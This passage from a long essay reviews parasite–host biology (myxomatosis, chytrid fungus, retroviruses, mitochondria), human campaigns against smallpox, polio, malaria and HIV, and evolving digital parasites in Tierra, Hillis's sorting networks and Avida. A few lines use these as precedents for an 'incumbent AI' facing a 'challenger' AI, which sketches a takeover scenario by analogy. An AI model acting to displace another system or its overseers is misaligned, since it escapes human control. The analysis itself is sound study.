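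Then the virus became more dangerous again. Virus samples from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits, which have no evolved resistance to myxomatosis, by causing an immune collapse that earlier strains had not. Kerr and colleagues found the same syndrome when they tested samples from 2012 to 2015. The deadliest sample killed six out of six susceptible rabbits in about nine days on average, compared with 12.5 days for the notoriously lethal strain behind the European epidemic. But when other researchers gave the 1990s viruses to wild rabbits from that period, about half or fewer died. The virus had apparently evolved to overcome the wild rabbits' new resistance, which made it deadliest to rabbits without that resistance.

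Kerr and colleagues suspect that selection favoured viruses that suppress inflammation in the skin, because this keeps the virus available to mosquitoes for longer. They think the immune collapse is a side effect. They also warn against comparing the modern strains directly with the old ones. Many of the recent deaths involved bacteria multiplying unchecked in rabbits with no working immune defences, and antibiotics prolonged survival in an earlier trial, although they had not done so with the original strain.

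Cooke and colleagues doubt that this was a simple arms race between two species. Resistance rose quickly for ten years, barely changed for the next ten to fifteen, and rose again after European rabbit fleas, which also carry the virus, had spread through much of south-eastern Australia. An arms race alone would not easily produce such an uneven rise. Nobody has measured the rabbits' resistance for almost thirty years, so it is hard to say what has happened since.

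The myxoma virus at first killed 499 of every 500 rabbits it infected. With people's help, it cut Australia's rabbit population by more than 90%, but Australia still has both rabbits and myxomatosis.

### The frog fungus

The best evidence that a parasite can drive host species extinct comes from *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, a chytrid fungus that infects the skin of amphibians. In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) attributed declines in at least 501 species, or 6.5% of described amphibian species, to chytrid disease. They classed 90 of the 501 as confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and found that another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. A related fungus caused one of the declines, in a salamander, and *B. dendrobatidis* caused the rest. Of 292 surviving species with known trends,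 only 60 showed any sign of recovery, mostly small increases in individual populations.

The fungus probably came from Asia, and trade in animals helped to spread it. Declines peaked in the 1980s, but scientists did not discover the fungus until 1998, so most of the study's attributions are retrospective, which is its weak point. In a comment on the study, Lambert, Womack and twelve co-authors (2020) tried to rebuild its ratings of the evidence from the published data table and got a different rating for more than half of the species. Many fell from "multiple lines of evidence" to expert opinion alone. Even on the original ratings, only 4.6% of the species had robust sampling from before and after the decline. The critics agreed that the disease had devastated amphibians, but disputed that anyone could tell from these data which species it had affected, and how many.

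Scheele and colleagues replied in their *Response to Comment* (2020) that the critics had treated four columns of the table as all the evidence, when the ratings also drew on 454 references and on specialists' knowledge of each species. They also defended using papers published before the fungus was discovered. For example, a 1989 paper recorded that Australia's corroboree frogs declined during a drought, and later research showed that chytrid disease was involved. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't make the ratings reproducible, so 501 and 90 are best read as informed estimates.

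New evidence from Brazil supports the retrospective approach. Frogs vanished from the Boracéia research station in the Atlantic Forest between 1979 and 1982. Some scientists had blamed the climate, according to Penn State's *Ecological cold case* (2026). A team from Penn State and the Smithsonian swabbed museum specimens from the area. They found the fungus on 57 of 97 frogs collected after the die-off and on none of 230 collected before it, according to ECOticias' *Smithsonian scientists swabbed 327 museum frogs* (2026).

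*Overcoming Detection Lag in a Cryptic Panzootic* reports that none of the infected frogs from 1983 belonged to a species with a documented decline, while 93% of the frogs from species that had not declined carried the fungus. The researchers suggest that susceptible frogs died too soon after infection for anyone to collect them, and that the tolerant species may have sustained the fungus.

If they are right, this explains how the fungus survives the kind of host shortage that saved the rabbits. A fungus that lived on only one susceptible frog species would decline as that species became rare. But this one infects a very wide range of amphibians, some of which tolerate it, and it can also persist in the environment, so the last few frogs of a dying species are in as much danger as the first. Species that live in a small area are in even more danger, because the fungus can reach every frog.

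Hasik, Ilvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Parasitism as a driver of host diversification*, nevertheless write that definitive evidence of extinction by parasites is lacking, meaning extinction without human involvement. The cases they discuss, including the native rats of Christmas Island, the frogs of Panama and bats with a fungal disease called white-nose syndrome, are all connected in some way with human activity. Natural extinction is possible in mathematical models. Buckingham and Ashby cite some models in which coevolution ends with the host extinct and others in which the parasite dies out. Parasites may well have caused natural extinctions, but these would be very hard to recognise afterwards.

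### Meeting as strangers

The myxoma virus and the chytrid fungus did their worst damage to hosts with no previous exposure to them. Myxoma barely affects the tapeti, a long-standing host. Scheele and colleagues found no reported declines from the fungus in Asia, where it likely originated, although researchers know less about the amphibians there. *Genomic Signatures of Endemic Pathogen Exposure in a Declining Amphibian* mentions Japanese frogs that resist the fungus and have probably lived with it for a long time. HIV fits the same pattern, since sooty mangabeys, the West African monkeys that carry a related virus, show no symptoms.

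A host that has never met a parasite has had no selection to resist it, which is the extreme case of the rare-enemy effect. Selection has also had no chance to adjust the parasite's virulence to the new host, and Kun and colleagues stress that virulence can start too low as well as too high. Most parasites that reach an unfamiliar host probably have little effect because they don't fit it, and nobody records those failures. Severe damage is therefore a possible but unusual result of a first meeting.

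Parasites can become more harmful even after a long time with a host. Smallpox seems to have become deadlier over centuries in humans, and the myxoma virus grew more dangerous after forty years with its new host. But a host population usually has time to respond if enough of its members survive. Common midwife toads in Europe are susceptible to the chytrid fungus, and some populations suffer repeated outbreaks while others coexist with it. *Early maturation of host antimicrobial peptide defences is associated with host–pathogen coexistence* links this difference to when the toads' defences develop. In the populations that coexist with the fungus, the toads' skin has developed its antimicrobial defences by the time they change from tadpoles into adults.

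### Staying for good

Some parasites have lasted far longer than any infection by becoming part of the host. Retroviruses, the group that includes HIV, insert DNA into their host's genome, and the host's descendants can sometimes inherit it. About 8% of human DNA came from retroviruses this way, most of it tens of millions of years ago, while the sequences that encode a person's own proteins make up less than 2%.

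Transposons, stretches of DNA that can copy or move themselves to new places in the genome, have spread even more widely. Together with the retroviral remains, they make up almost half of the human genome. One transposon, Alu, is only about 300 bases long and encodes no protein, but it has reached more than a million copies by using the copying enzyme of another transposon, LINE-1, so it is in effect a parasite of a parasite.

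Transposable elements make up about half of the human genome, and few organisms of any kind have as many copies, but they have far less than half of the control over the body. Mutations have disabled nearly all of these sequences, and cells chemically silence most of the rest. Perhaps a hundred copies of LINE-1 in each person can still move. A copy that moves occasionally causes a disease by landing in a gene, but otherwise the person carries on as before.

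A few of the viral genes now have important functions. Retroviruses have an envelope protein that fuses the virus with the cell it is entering. Humans have two genes, the syncytins, that began as envelope genes of ancient retroviruses. Their proteins now fuse cells of the placenta into a continuous layer, through which the fetus gets its food and oxygen. Mice have syncytins from different viruses, and mouse embryos without one of them die in the womb. The rest of each virus stopped working long ago, but the syncytin gene survived because it helps its host reproduce, which is now the only way the gene can be copied.

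Mitochondria, which release energy from food inside nearly all animal and plant cells, went furthest in this direction. They descend from bacteria that began living inside another kind of cell more than a billion years ago. Biologists still argue about whether those bacteria arrived as parasites, prey or partners, so mitochondria may not count as parasites. If they do, they are the most successful parasites known, because almost no complex cell can live without them.

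The bacteria that became mitochondria made themselves indispensable by merging with their host rather than defeating it, and they lost their independence in the process. A human mitochondrion has 37 genes, only 13 of which encode proteins, and depends on the cell's nucleus for more than a thousand other proteins. Some of the bacteria's genes moved into the nucleus and now serve the whole cell. Some conflict remains between mitochondria and the rest of the cell. Most plants inherit mitochondria only through the seed parent, so a mitochondrial gene that stops a plant making pollen can spread by diverting resources to seeds. In several species, genes in the nucleus have evolved that restore pollen production. By Queller and Strassmann's measure, mitochondria have some power over a few outcomes, and on most others their interests match those of the rest of the cell.

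### Taking the host's place

Parasites often achieve the first two of the four outcomes, getting in and persisting, and they sometimes do severe harm. Displacement is much rarer. The chytrid fungus has probably achieved it many times in the weaker sense, which only requires removing the stronger party. But when a frog species dies out, the fungus doesn't take over its role, such as catching insects, which either passes to other animals or goes unfilled.

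In Britain, a parasite has helped one host replace another. Grey squirrels from North America carry a poxvirus that hardly affects them but kills native red squirrels. Hasik and colleagues cite the virus as one reason that greys have replaced reds.

Parasitoids always kill their hosts. Many wasps, for example, lay their eggs in caterpillars, and the larvae eat the caterpillar from the inside. But the next generation of wasps needs caterpillars too, so a wasp with only one host species tends to become scarce when its host does. A parasitoid with other hosts is more dangerous, as the fungus was. In 1925 entomologists brought a parasitic fly to Fiji to control a moth that was destroying the coconut palms. The fly could also live on other moths. The coconut moth soon disappeared, but the fly did not replace it as an eater of coconut leaves. The moth may be extinct, although some biologists think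 it survives elsewhere.

In transmissible cancers, the parasite comes from the host itself. People first saw Tasmanian devils with facial tumours in 1996. The tumour cells all descend from a single devil that died long ago, and they spread when devils bite each other. The disease is nearly always fatal, and some local populations fell by 80% or more. Devils bite each other often in the mating season even when there are few of them, so a shortage of hosts slows the disease less than it normally would. Early models predicted extinction, but devils have so far survived in low numbers, and some populations show genetic signs of adapting.

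A similar cancer in dogs spreads mainly through mating and has outlived the dog it came from by thousands of years. Its cells still contain most of a dog's genome, so by that measure it is hardly simpler than its host. But a tumour has no legs, gut or brain, so it can't live as a dog does and has to live on dogs as a parasite.

The clearest takeover is in ants. In some species, a young queen can't found a colony alone. She slips into the nest of another species and kills the resident queen, and the workers then raise her young. As the old workers die, her own daughters replace them, until the whole colony belongs to her species. But she is as complex as the queen she killed, and usually a close relative. She can replace the old queen because she can also lay eggs, which a virus that killed the queen could not do.

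## What happens when the host can plan?

People can work out what is harming them, unlike caterpillars that a parasite makes climb or frogs dying of a fungus. This makes humanity's fight against infectious disease the closest natural case of an intelligent host facing simple exploiters. So far people have eradicated two parasites, meaning that they permanently ended new infections worldwide. They have nearly eradicated two more, and they still live with almost all the rest.

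### What planning adds

Evolved defences respond to what has already happened. The adaptive immune system targets a parasite only after exposure to it, and a species becomes resistant only after its less resistant members have died or failed to breed. Australia's rabbits took about ten generations to evolve useful resistance to myxomatosis, and the virus killed most of them in the meantime.

A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless version or piece of the parasite, so that memory cells are in place before the real one arrives. Researchers published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, the first volunteers received a vaccine in March, and several countries were vaccinating the public by December.

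Knowing how a parasite lives also lets people attack it where its defences are useless. Trypanosomes change their coats so often that nobody has made a vaccine against sleeping sickness. But changing coats doesn't protect them from drugs, and it doesn't stop people from trapping the tsetse flies that carry them. Health workers have relied on screening, drugs and fly control instead, and cases have fallen by 98% since 1999, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) release carried by allAfrica (2026).

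A host can plan a defense without fully understanding the parasite. The English doctor Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered a virus. He knew only that people who had caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, didn't seem to catch smallpox.

Planning also avoids two limits of natural selection. A defence spreads through a species if it helps the individuals that have it, or their relatives, and selection for it weakens as the parasite becomes rare. People can agree to do things that mainly benefit strangers, and they can search harder for a disease as cases become rarer, both of which were needed to end smallpox.

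### Smallpox

In 1967, 10 to 15 million people a year were catching smallpox in the 31 countries where it was constantly present. The main form killed about 30% of the people who caught it. That year, WHO began an intensified campaign with a target of eradicating the disease within ten years.

The campaign began with mass vaccination. Immunity deprives a parasite of hosts just as deaths do, so an epidemic shrinks once the susceptible share of the population is below 1/R₀. The share of people who need to be immune is therefore anything above

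1 − 1/R₀

Many estimates of R₀ for smallpox are around 5, which implies a herd immunity threshold of about 80%. The eradication campaign aimed to vaccinate more than 80% of people in countries with endemic smallpox, according to the online history magazine Origins.

Even when most of a country was vaccinated, the virus could keep circulating in a slum or a group of nomads where hardly anyone was. The American epidemiologist William Foege, working in Nigeria without enough vaccine for everyone, developed a method called surveillance and containment that dealt with this. Health workers looked for cases, isolated each patient, and vaccinated the household and everyone else the patient had recently met, which left a ring of immune people around each case. They also tried to trace who had infected the patient, which could lead them to other outbreaks.

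It worked because smallpox develops slowly. A person usually becomes ill about 12 days after infection and isn't infectious before that. Vaccination within three or four days of exposure usually prevents the disease or makes it milder, so a team that arrived promptly could still protect people who were already infected.

Containment could also succeed where coverage was well below 80%. When half the population is immune, each patient infects 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 others, and the outbreak grows. If containment prevents two-thirds of those infections, each patient infects 0.83 others and the outbreak dies out.

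By September 1973 smallpox remained in only five countries: Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal and Pakistan. In India, health workers went from house to house with a photograph of a child with smallpox, and later offered rewards for reporting a case. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in October 1977, less than ten months after the target date. The only known cases since then came from a laboratory accident in England the following year. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep the virus.

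The campaign was cheap. The Center for Global Development, an American research institute, estimates that it cost $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979, or about $300 million in all, and that the countries that had the disease paid two thirds of this. The campaign was also unusually cooperative, with the United States and the Soviet Union working together during the Cold War.

The second success was against rinderpest, a cattle disease caused by a relative of the measles virus. In the 1890s it killed most of the cattle in large parts of eastern and southern Africa. Vaccination campaigns ended it. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

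### Why those two

Three traits made smallpox unusually vulnerable to eradication. It infected only people, so animals could not reintroduce it. Nearly every patient had an obvious rash, so health workers could find the cases. And one vaccine protected against every strain, and the virus never evolved resistance to it.

Few other parasites have all three.

| Disease | Could animals sustain it? | Are cases easy to find? | Do the main tools keep working? |
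|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | No | Yes, from the rash | Yes, one vaccine for all strains |
| Rinderpest | Wild animals caught it but did not sustain it without cattle | Usually, because most outbreaks were severe | Yes, one vaccine for all strains |
| Polio | No | No, because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis | Yes, but the live vaccine can turn harmful |
| Guinea worm | Yes, especially dogs | Yes, but only about a year after infection | Yes, though there is no vaccine or drug |
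| Malaria | Not the deadliest species | No, because many carriers have no symptoms | No, because parasites and mosquitoes evolve resistance |

Yellow fever shows how much the first trait matters. In the early twentieth century, the Rockefeller Foundation tried to eradicate the disease by clearing mosquitoes from cities. In the 1930s, researchers established that the virus also circulates among forest monkeys, which ended any realistic hope of eradication. An excellent vaccine has existed since 1937, but vaccinating people can't eliminate the virus from the forest.

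### Guinea worm

People catch Guinea worm by drinking water that contains its larvae. About a year later a worm up to a metre long comes out through a painful blister, usually on the leg or foot. Many sufferers put the limb in water to relieve the burning, and the worm then releases more larvae.

People can interrupt the cycle at each of these steps. They can filter drinking water through cloth, treat ponds with a chemical that kills larvae, and keep anyone with an emerging worm out of the water. Without a vaccine or medicine, the campaign led by the Carter Center, an American charity, has cut human cases from an estimated 3.5 million a year in 1986 to 15 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to the Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026).

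In 2025, national programmes investigated more than a million reports of possible infections, nearly all within 24 hours, and found ten people with the disease. Natural selection would produce hardly any defence against a parasite this rare.

But the same species of worm also infects animals. Six countries reported a provisional total of 683 infected animals in 2025, including 445 in Cameroon and 147 in Chad. The total rose slightly from 2024, even though four countries reduced theirs. Persuasion won't keep a dog with a blister out of a pond, and WHO can't declare the disease eradicated until the animal infections end too.

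### Polio

Polio has no animal reservoir and there are good vaccines against it. When the global campaign began in 1988, the disease paralysed about 350,000 people a year, mostly children, and the goal was to eradicate it by 2000. Two of the three types of wild virus are gone, but type 1 survives in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

The figures up to 2025 in the table below come from WHO (2026). For 2026, Herriman (2026), in *Polio*, reported 50 cases in Afghanistan by early November, and Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026) put Pakistan's total at 11 on 1 December.

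| Year | Afghanistan | Pakistan | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 56 | 84 | 140 |
| 2021 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 2022 | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 99 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| 2026 (incomplete) | 50 | 11 | at least 61 |

Two of the reasons for the delay are biological. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus has usually infected a couple of hundred people by the time a doctor sees a case, which is too late for ring vaccination. The oral vaccine also contains a live, weakened virus. Where too few children have had the vaccine, that virus can spread and mutate until it causes paralysis. WHO's August figures include vaccine-derived cases of type 3 in Nigeria and Chad.

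The other reasons are political, and they probably matter more, since nearly every other country has ended wild polio despite facing the same biology. In 2011 the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination campaign in Pakistan to search for Osama bin Laden, which made many parents more suspicious of vaccinators. Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for ‘fresh thinking’ and ‘country ownership’* describes a persistent belief that eradication is something the West wants, along with boycotts and attacks that have killed polio workers and police officers. KabulNow (2026) reports that insecurity and distrust hamper vaccination in Afghanistan, and that WHO has urged the Taliban authorities to explore vaccinating from house to house.

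The border makes all of this harder. Afghan officials attribute this year's rise to refugees returning from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Pakistan's laboratory found that the viruses from three cases near the border had genetic links to Afghanistan. When the two countries closed their land border in October 2025, Afghan samples could no longer reach that laboratory, and WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* describes a large backlog of untested samples. The backlog is probably why early reports gave Afghanistan only nine cases for 2025 and the count later rose to 21. The two countries still cooperate on vaccination and plan to run their next campaigns simultaneously from 12 to 18 December.

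### Malaria

Malaria is the clearest failure. WHO launched a global eradication programme in 1955, based largely on the insecticide DDT and the drug chloroquine, and abandoned it in 1969. Mosquitoes had evolved resistance to DDT and parasites to chloroquine, and money ran short. In Sri Lanka, cases fell from more than a million a year in the 1940s to fewer than 20 in 1963. The government then cut back on spraying, and by the end of the decade cases had risen to over half a million. Sri Lanka did not eliminate malaria until the 2010s.

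In *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), WHO estimates that there were 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths worldwide in 2024, about 9 million more cases than the year before. WHO also estimates that newer tools, including vaccines and nets treated with two chemicals, prevented 170 million cases and a million deaths in 2024.

Figures from individual countries since then vary. Burkina Faso reported 32% fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026) reports a fall from 2.4 million cases in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026. But *DRC records nearly 30,000 malaria deaths in 2025* (Boechat, 2026) reports more than 26 million infections and 29,938 deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo that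 year. Xinhua's *Malaria kills 122 in Namibia as cases top 122,000* (2026) reports that Namibia had 122,612 cases by early September 2026, and that an earlier round of insecticide spraying reached only about 40% of the targeted homes, against a recommended 85%.

Human plans to control malaria now drive natural selection in the parasite and the mosquitoes that carry it. Mosquitoes resist pyrethroids, the standard insecticides for bed nets, in 48 countries. Parasites partly resistant to artemisinin, the basis of current treatment, have been found or are suspected in at least eight African countries. The most common rapid test for malaria detects a protein called HRP2, and parasites that have lost the gene for it can give a negative result. A patient with a false negative may go untreated, so the parasite benefits from a deletion that would have been no use to it before the test existed.

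The other problem is a lack of money. The world spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, less than half the $9.3 billion needed under WHO's strategy. The entire smallpox campaign still cost less than one month of malaria spending at the 2024 rate, or about six months' worth after adjusting for inflation.

### Antibiotic resistance

Antibiotics gave people a large advantage over bacteria, and resistance has been reducing it ever since. Most antibiotics come from compounds that soil microbes make, so genes for resisting them existed long before medicine used them. Bacteria can also pass these genes to one another, sometimes between species. A bacterium infecting a hospital patient can therefore become resistant without a new mutation if a neighbour already has the gene.

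The most thorough estimate of the resulting deaths is in the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project's 2024 paper in *The Lancet*. The project estimated that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, meaning that those people would have survived if their infections had responded to drugs. Another 3.57 million people died with resistant infections that might have killed them anyway, for a total of 4.71 million. The project forecast 39 million directly caused deaths between 2025 and 2050. These estimates come from models and are weakest for the poorest countries, where few laboratories test for resistance.

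Much of the problem comes from incentives. Each course of antibiotics helps one patient, or one farmer's animals, while the resistance it encourages affects everybody. New antibiotics also make little money, because doctors sensibly keep them in reserve. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt the following year.

AI may speed up the search for new drugs. In August 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described two antibiotics designed with generative AI, one for drug-resistant gonorrhoea and one for MRSA, a resistant staph infection. Both worked in mice. But human trials usually take years, and no AI-designed antibiotic seems to have reached ordinary patients by late 2026. Faster discovery also wouldn't stop bacteria from evolving resistance to a drug once it is widely used.

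### Three drugs at once

HIV treatment is the best example of planning that deals with a parasite's ability to evolve. Doctors began using the first HIV drug, AZT, in 1987. Patients improved, but resistant virus often took over within months to a couple of years. In the mid-1990s doctors began giving three drugs together, and the US death rate from HIV fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997.

Resistance to three drugs at once is rare for the same reason as escape from three kinds of killer T cell at once. If resistance to each drug requires a different mutation, and each mutation arises independently in one of every 10⁵ copies of the virus, then all three occur together in one of every 10⁵ × 10⁵ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁵ copies. The following figures count each newly infected cell (10⁷ to 10⁸ a day without treatment) as one copy.

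| Drugs to resist | How often resistance arises | In one untreated patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 10⁵ copies | 100 to 1,000 times a day |
| 2 | Once in 10¹⁰ copies | Once every 100 to 1,000 days |
| 3 | Once in 10¹⁵ copies | Once every 27,000 to 270,000 years |

This explains why one drug fails and three usually work. In practice the odds are even better, because the drugs also stop nearly all copying.

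The calculation depends on several assumptions, and treatment can fail when any of them is wrong. One is that the virus needs a separate mutation to resist each drug. Some HIV drugs work in such similar ways that a single mutation defeats several of them, so combining two of those is little better than using one. Another assumption is that the virus starts with no resistance. In the early 1990s, doctors often added a new drug to one that was already failing, so the virus needed only one more mutation each time.

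All three drugs must also be present together. If a patient stops taking them, the one that leaves the body most slowly may act alone for days or weeks. Finally, HIV can combine mutations from two viruses that infect the same cell, which makes resistance to several drugs more likely than the product of the separate probabilities.

Roughly nine million people with HIV are not on treatment, and together they produce about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ newly infected cells a day. If one in 10¹⁵ of those cells carries a virus resistant to all three drugs, such a virus arises somewhere in the world at least every couple of weeks. It rarely matters, because in a person who isn't taking the drugs the mutations give the virus no advantage and often slow it down. Combination therapy works partly because the resistant viruses arise mostly in people who aren't taking the drugs.

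Doctors use the same principle against tuberculosis and malaria. The standard malaria treatments pair artemisinin with a longer-lasting partner drug. Where parasites partly resist artemisinin, more of them survive it and the partner drug has to kill them alone. WHO sees possible signs that some partner drugs are becoming less effective. Three-drug combinations have worked well against HIV for thirty years, though they don't cure the infection.

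### How far planning gets

Humans have made only a handful of serious global attempts to eradicate a disease. Smallpox and rinderpest are gone, and polio and Guinea worm are nearly gone, but the early campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria failed. About 1,400 species of microbes and worms are known to infect people, and only one has been eradicated, but most of them cause little trouble and nobody has tried to eradicate them.

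Even short of eradication, planning has produced results in a few decades that no species could have reached by evolving in that time. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) counts 47 countries certified free of malaria. WHO's *Progress against neglected tropical diseases requires sustained action* (2026) reports that 63 countries had eliminated at least one neglected tropical disease by June 2026, up from 42 at the end of 2020.

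Rich, stable countries give only a rough idea of how much more people could do if they cooperated better. They have mostly got rid of malaria and wild polio, so those diseases probably persist elsewhere largely because of poverty, war and distrust. But the same countries still have HIV, influenza and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Better coordination would help with these, for instance by getting more people onto HIV treatment and reducing unnecessary use of antibiotics, but it would not by itself clear dormant HIV from resting cells or stop bacteria from sharing genes.

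An intelligent host can wipe out a simple parasite that has nowhere to hide and can't change fast enough. A parasite that hides well or evolves quickly can survive for a long time, even if the host understands it in molecular detail. Borders and limited budgets hinder humanity's efforts to eradicate disease. An incumbent AI might not have those problems, in which case the diseases that survive in rich countries are the more relevant precedent for a challenger. Those diseases have sometimes done serious harm, but none has come close to displacing the people it infects.

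## Does the same happen when hosts and parasites are programs?

The hosts and parasites described so far are living things, but an incumbent AI and its challenger would be programs. Many of a parasite's methods depend on biochemistry, such as K3L's resemblance to one protein. If parasitism as a whole depended on biochemistry, it would be a poor guide to software. Since around 1990, researchers have tested whether parasitism needs biochemistry by letting programs copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a computer.

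### Parasites that nobody designed

The best evidence that parasitism doesn't need biochemistry comes from Tierra, a simulated computer. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes starting it with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Programs took turns running in a memory that held 60,000 instructions. Once the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Copying was slightly unreliable, so new variants kept appearing.

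Random changes to ordinary machine code nearly always break it, so Ray designed a more forgiving language with only 32 instructions. To jump, a Tierran program searches nearby memory for a matching label made of 0s and 1s instead of going to a numbered address, much as two molecules meet by chance and bind if they fit. Ray also gave each program a protected block of memory. Other programs could not overwrite the code in it, but they could read and run it.

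The original program copied itself by finding the labels at its beginning and end, subtracting one address from the other to get its length, and running a routine that copied that many instructions. The label on the copying routine was 1100 and the label at the end of the program was 1110, so changing a single digit could turn one into the other. A program with that mutation treated the start of its copying routine as its own end, calculated its length as 45 instructions, and produced offspring of that length, which had no copying routine.

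Such a program can't reproduce on its own. But when it searches for a copying routine, it may find one in a neighbour up to a few hundred instructions away and run that, which is why Ray called it a parasite. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, or within minutes on the larger computers he used.

The parasite does its host no direct harm, because the host goes on copying itself as before. But they compete for space, and the parasite has only 45 instructions to copy, compared with the host's 80, so it multiplies faster when every program gets the same amount of processor time. As parasites spread, hosts become scarce. Most parasites then have no copying routine within reach, so they make errors and the system deletes them. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

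Hosts also evolved resistance. Some 79-instruction programs did not support the 45-instruction parasite, which soon died out when Ray put it with them. These hosts dominated some runs for long periods, while new parasites repeatedly appeared and failed. Occasionally a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. Ray tested 15 versions of that length against a resistant host, and only one could persist.

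Some hosts went further and exploited their parasites. When a parasite ran the copying routine of one of these hosts, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the host's. From then on, the parasite's processor time went into copying the host. This drove the parasites extinct. The surviving programs were so similar that some evolved to depend on their neighbours' code to reproduce. A new kind of parasite, 27 instructions long, then evolved and exploited this cooperation.

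Parasites also affected how many kinds of program could coexist. Ray started a community with 20 kinds of host and turned mutation off. After 30 million instructions, eight kinds were left. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 kinds were left after 35 million instructions, including the parasite. These are single runs, but the results fit the pattern in living hosts, where parasites can stop the most successful type from taking over.

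The parasites in Tierra weren't always simpler than self-sufficient programs. *Evolving Parallel Computation*, a later report on the system, found that programs able to copy themselves unaided could eventually shrink from the ancestor's 80 bytes to 22, less than half the length of Ray's first parasite. The ancestor, which was also the original host, was long partly because a person had written it inefficiently.

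Ray's rules made parasites possible in Tierra, though nobody put any there. Programs could search for each other's code and run it, and equal shares of processor time favoured short programs. Tierra therefore shows that parasitism can arise without biochemistry when one program can use another's code, but not that it arises wherever programs compete.

### Tests that evolve

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, deliberately added parasites to help solve an engineering problem, designing sorting networks with as few comparisons as possible. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Each comparison swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. For 16 numbers, the best design in 1962 used 65 comparisons, and by 1969 people had reduced this to 60.

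Hillis tried to evolve a short sorting network from a population of 65,536. In each generation, the computer tested the networks on a sample of sequences, and the half that sorted best produced the next generation. The best network used 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 design. The population tended to reach a reasonable network and stop improving, because most changes made that network worse before they could make it better. Most of the tests had also become so easy that they couldn't distinguish a good network from a slightly better one.

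So Hillis let the tests evolve too. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 sequences, scored by how many of them the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. Sets that exposed more failures left more descendants. If many networks shared a weakness, the tests that exposed it became common, and those networks lost their advantage. This is negative frequency-dependent selection again, and it kept the population from settling. The best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than the human record.

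Hillis gave the networks some help by starting them all with the same 32 comparisons that most of the best human designs begin with. The tests are parasites only in a loose sense, because they use nothing that belongs to the network, and Hillis noted that one could equally call them predators. The experiment is therefore better evidence about coevolution than about parasitism. It also counts against the idea that attackers will wear a defender down, since these attackers made the defenders better.

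### Why Avida's hosts became more complex

Avida's parasites are closer to living ones, because they infect a host and take its resources. A host program gets what it needs to reproduce by performing at least one of nine logic functions. A function's difficulty depends on how many times the program has to use NAND, the only logic operation built into the language. NOT requires it once. The hardest, EQU, checks whether two bits are equal, which requires NAND five times and takes nearly 20 instructions working together. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues gave no extra reward for the harder functions.

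A parasite that shares a function with a host can infect it and take 80% of its processor time, which the parasite uses to copy itself. To avoid this, the host has to switch to a function that the parasites around it don't perform, because giving up all its functions would leave it without resources. Performing several functions makes a host easier to infect, unlike having extra traits in models of multi-trait defence, because a parasite needs to share only one of them.

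Zaman and colleagues ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, starting with hosts and parasites that could perform only NOT. The parasites began with their usual advantages, with generations about a third as long as the hosts' and twice as many mutations per copy. Hosts evolved EQU in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the others.

Harder functions give hosts no special protection in Avida, which counts against the obvious explanation, an arms race. A host that performs EQU is safe only from parasites that don't perform it, and the same is true of NOT. Hosts could in principle have alternated between two easy functions forever.

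The parasites prevented this by keeping their old functions. Most hosts performed only one function, but a single parasite often performed four or five, because each extra one let it infect another kind of host. If hosts gave up NOT and later returned to it, many parasites could still infect them. Zaman and colleagues call these inherited functions a memory. They stayed useful because several kinds of host survived at once. Hosts could escape only by evolving a function that was new to the parasites, and new functions tended to be harder because the easy ones were used up first.

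Changing what the hosts faced helped to test this explanation.

| What the hosts faced | How complex they became |
|---|---|
| No parasites | Least complex, and none evolved EQU |
| Parasites that evolved throughout | Most complex, and 17 of 50 populations evolved EQU |
| Evolving parasites, removed halfway through | In between |
| A fixed mixture of parasites from the middle of an earlier run | In between |
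| The changing parasites of an earlier run, replayed | In between |
| One parasite type at a time, each chosen to beat the latest host | About the same as with no parasites |

The last row is the most direct evidence for the memory. With only one type of host present at a time, a parasite gained little from being able to infect earlier types, and the hosts stayed simple. The fixed and replayed parasites had the memory but could not evolve in response to the current hosts. In the replayed runs, hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 populations, compared with 12 when the parasites could evolve.

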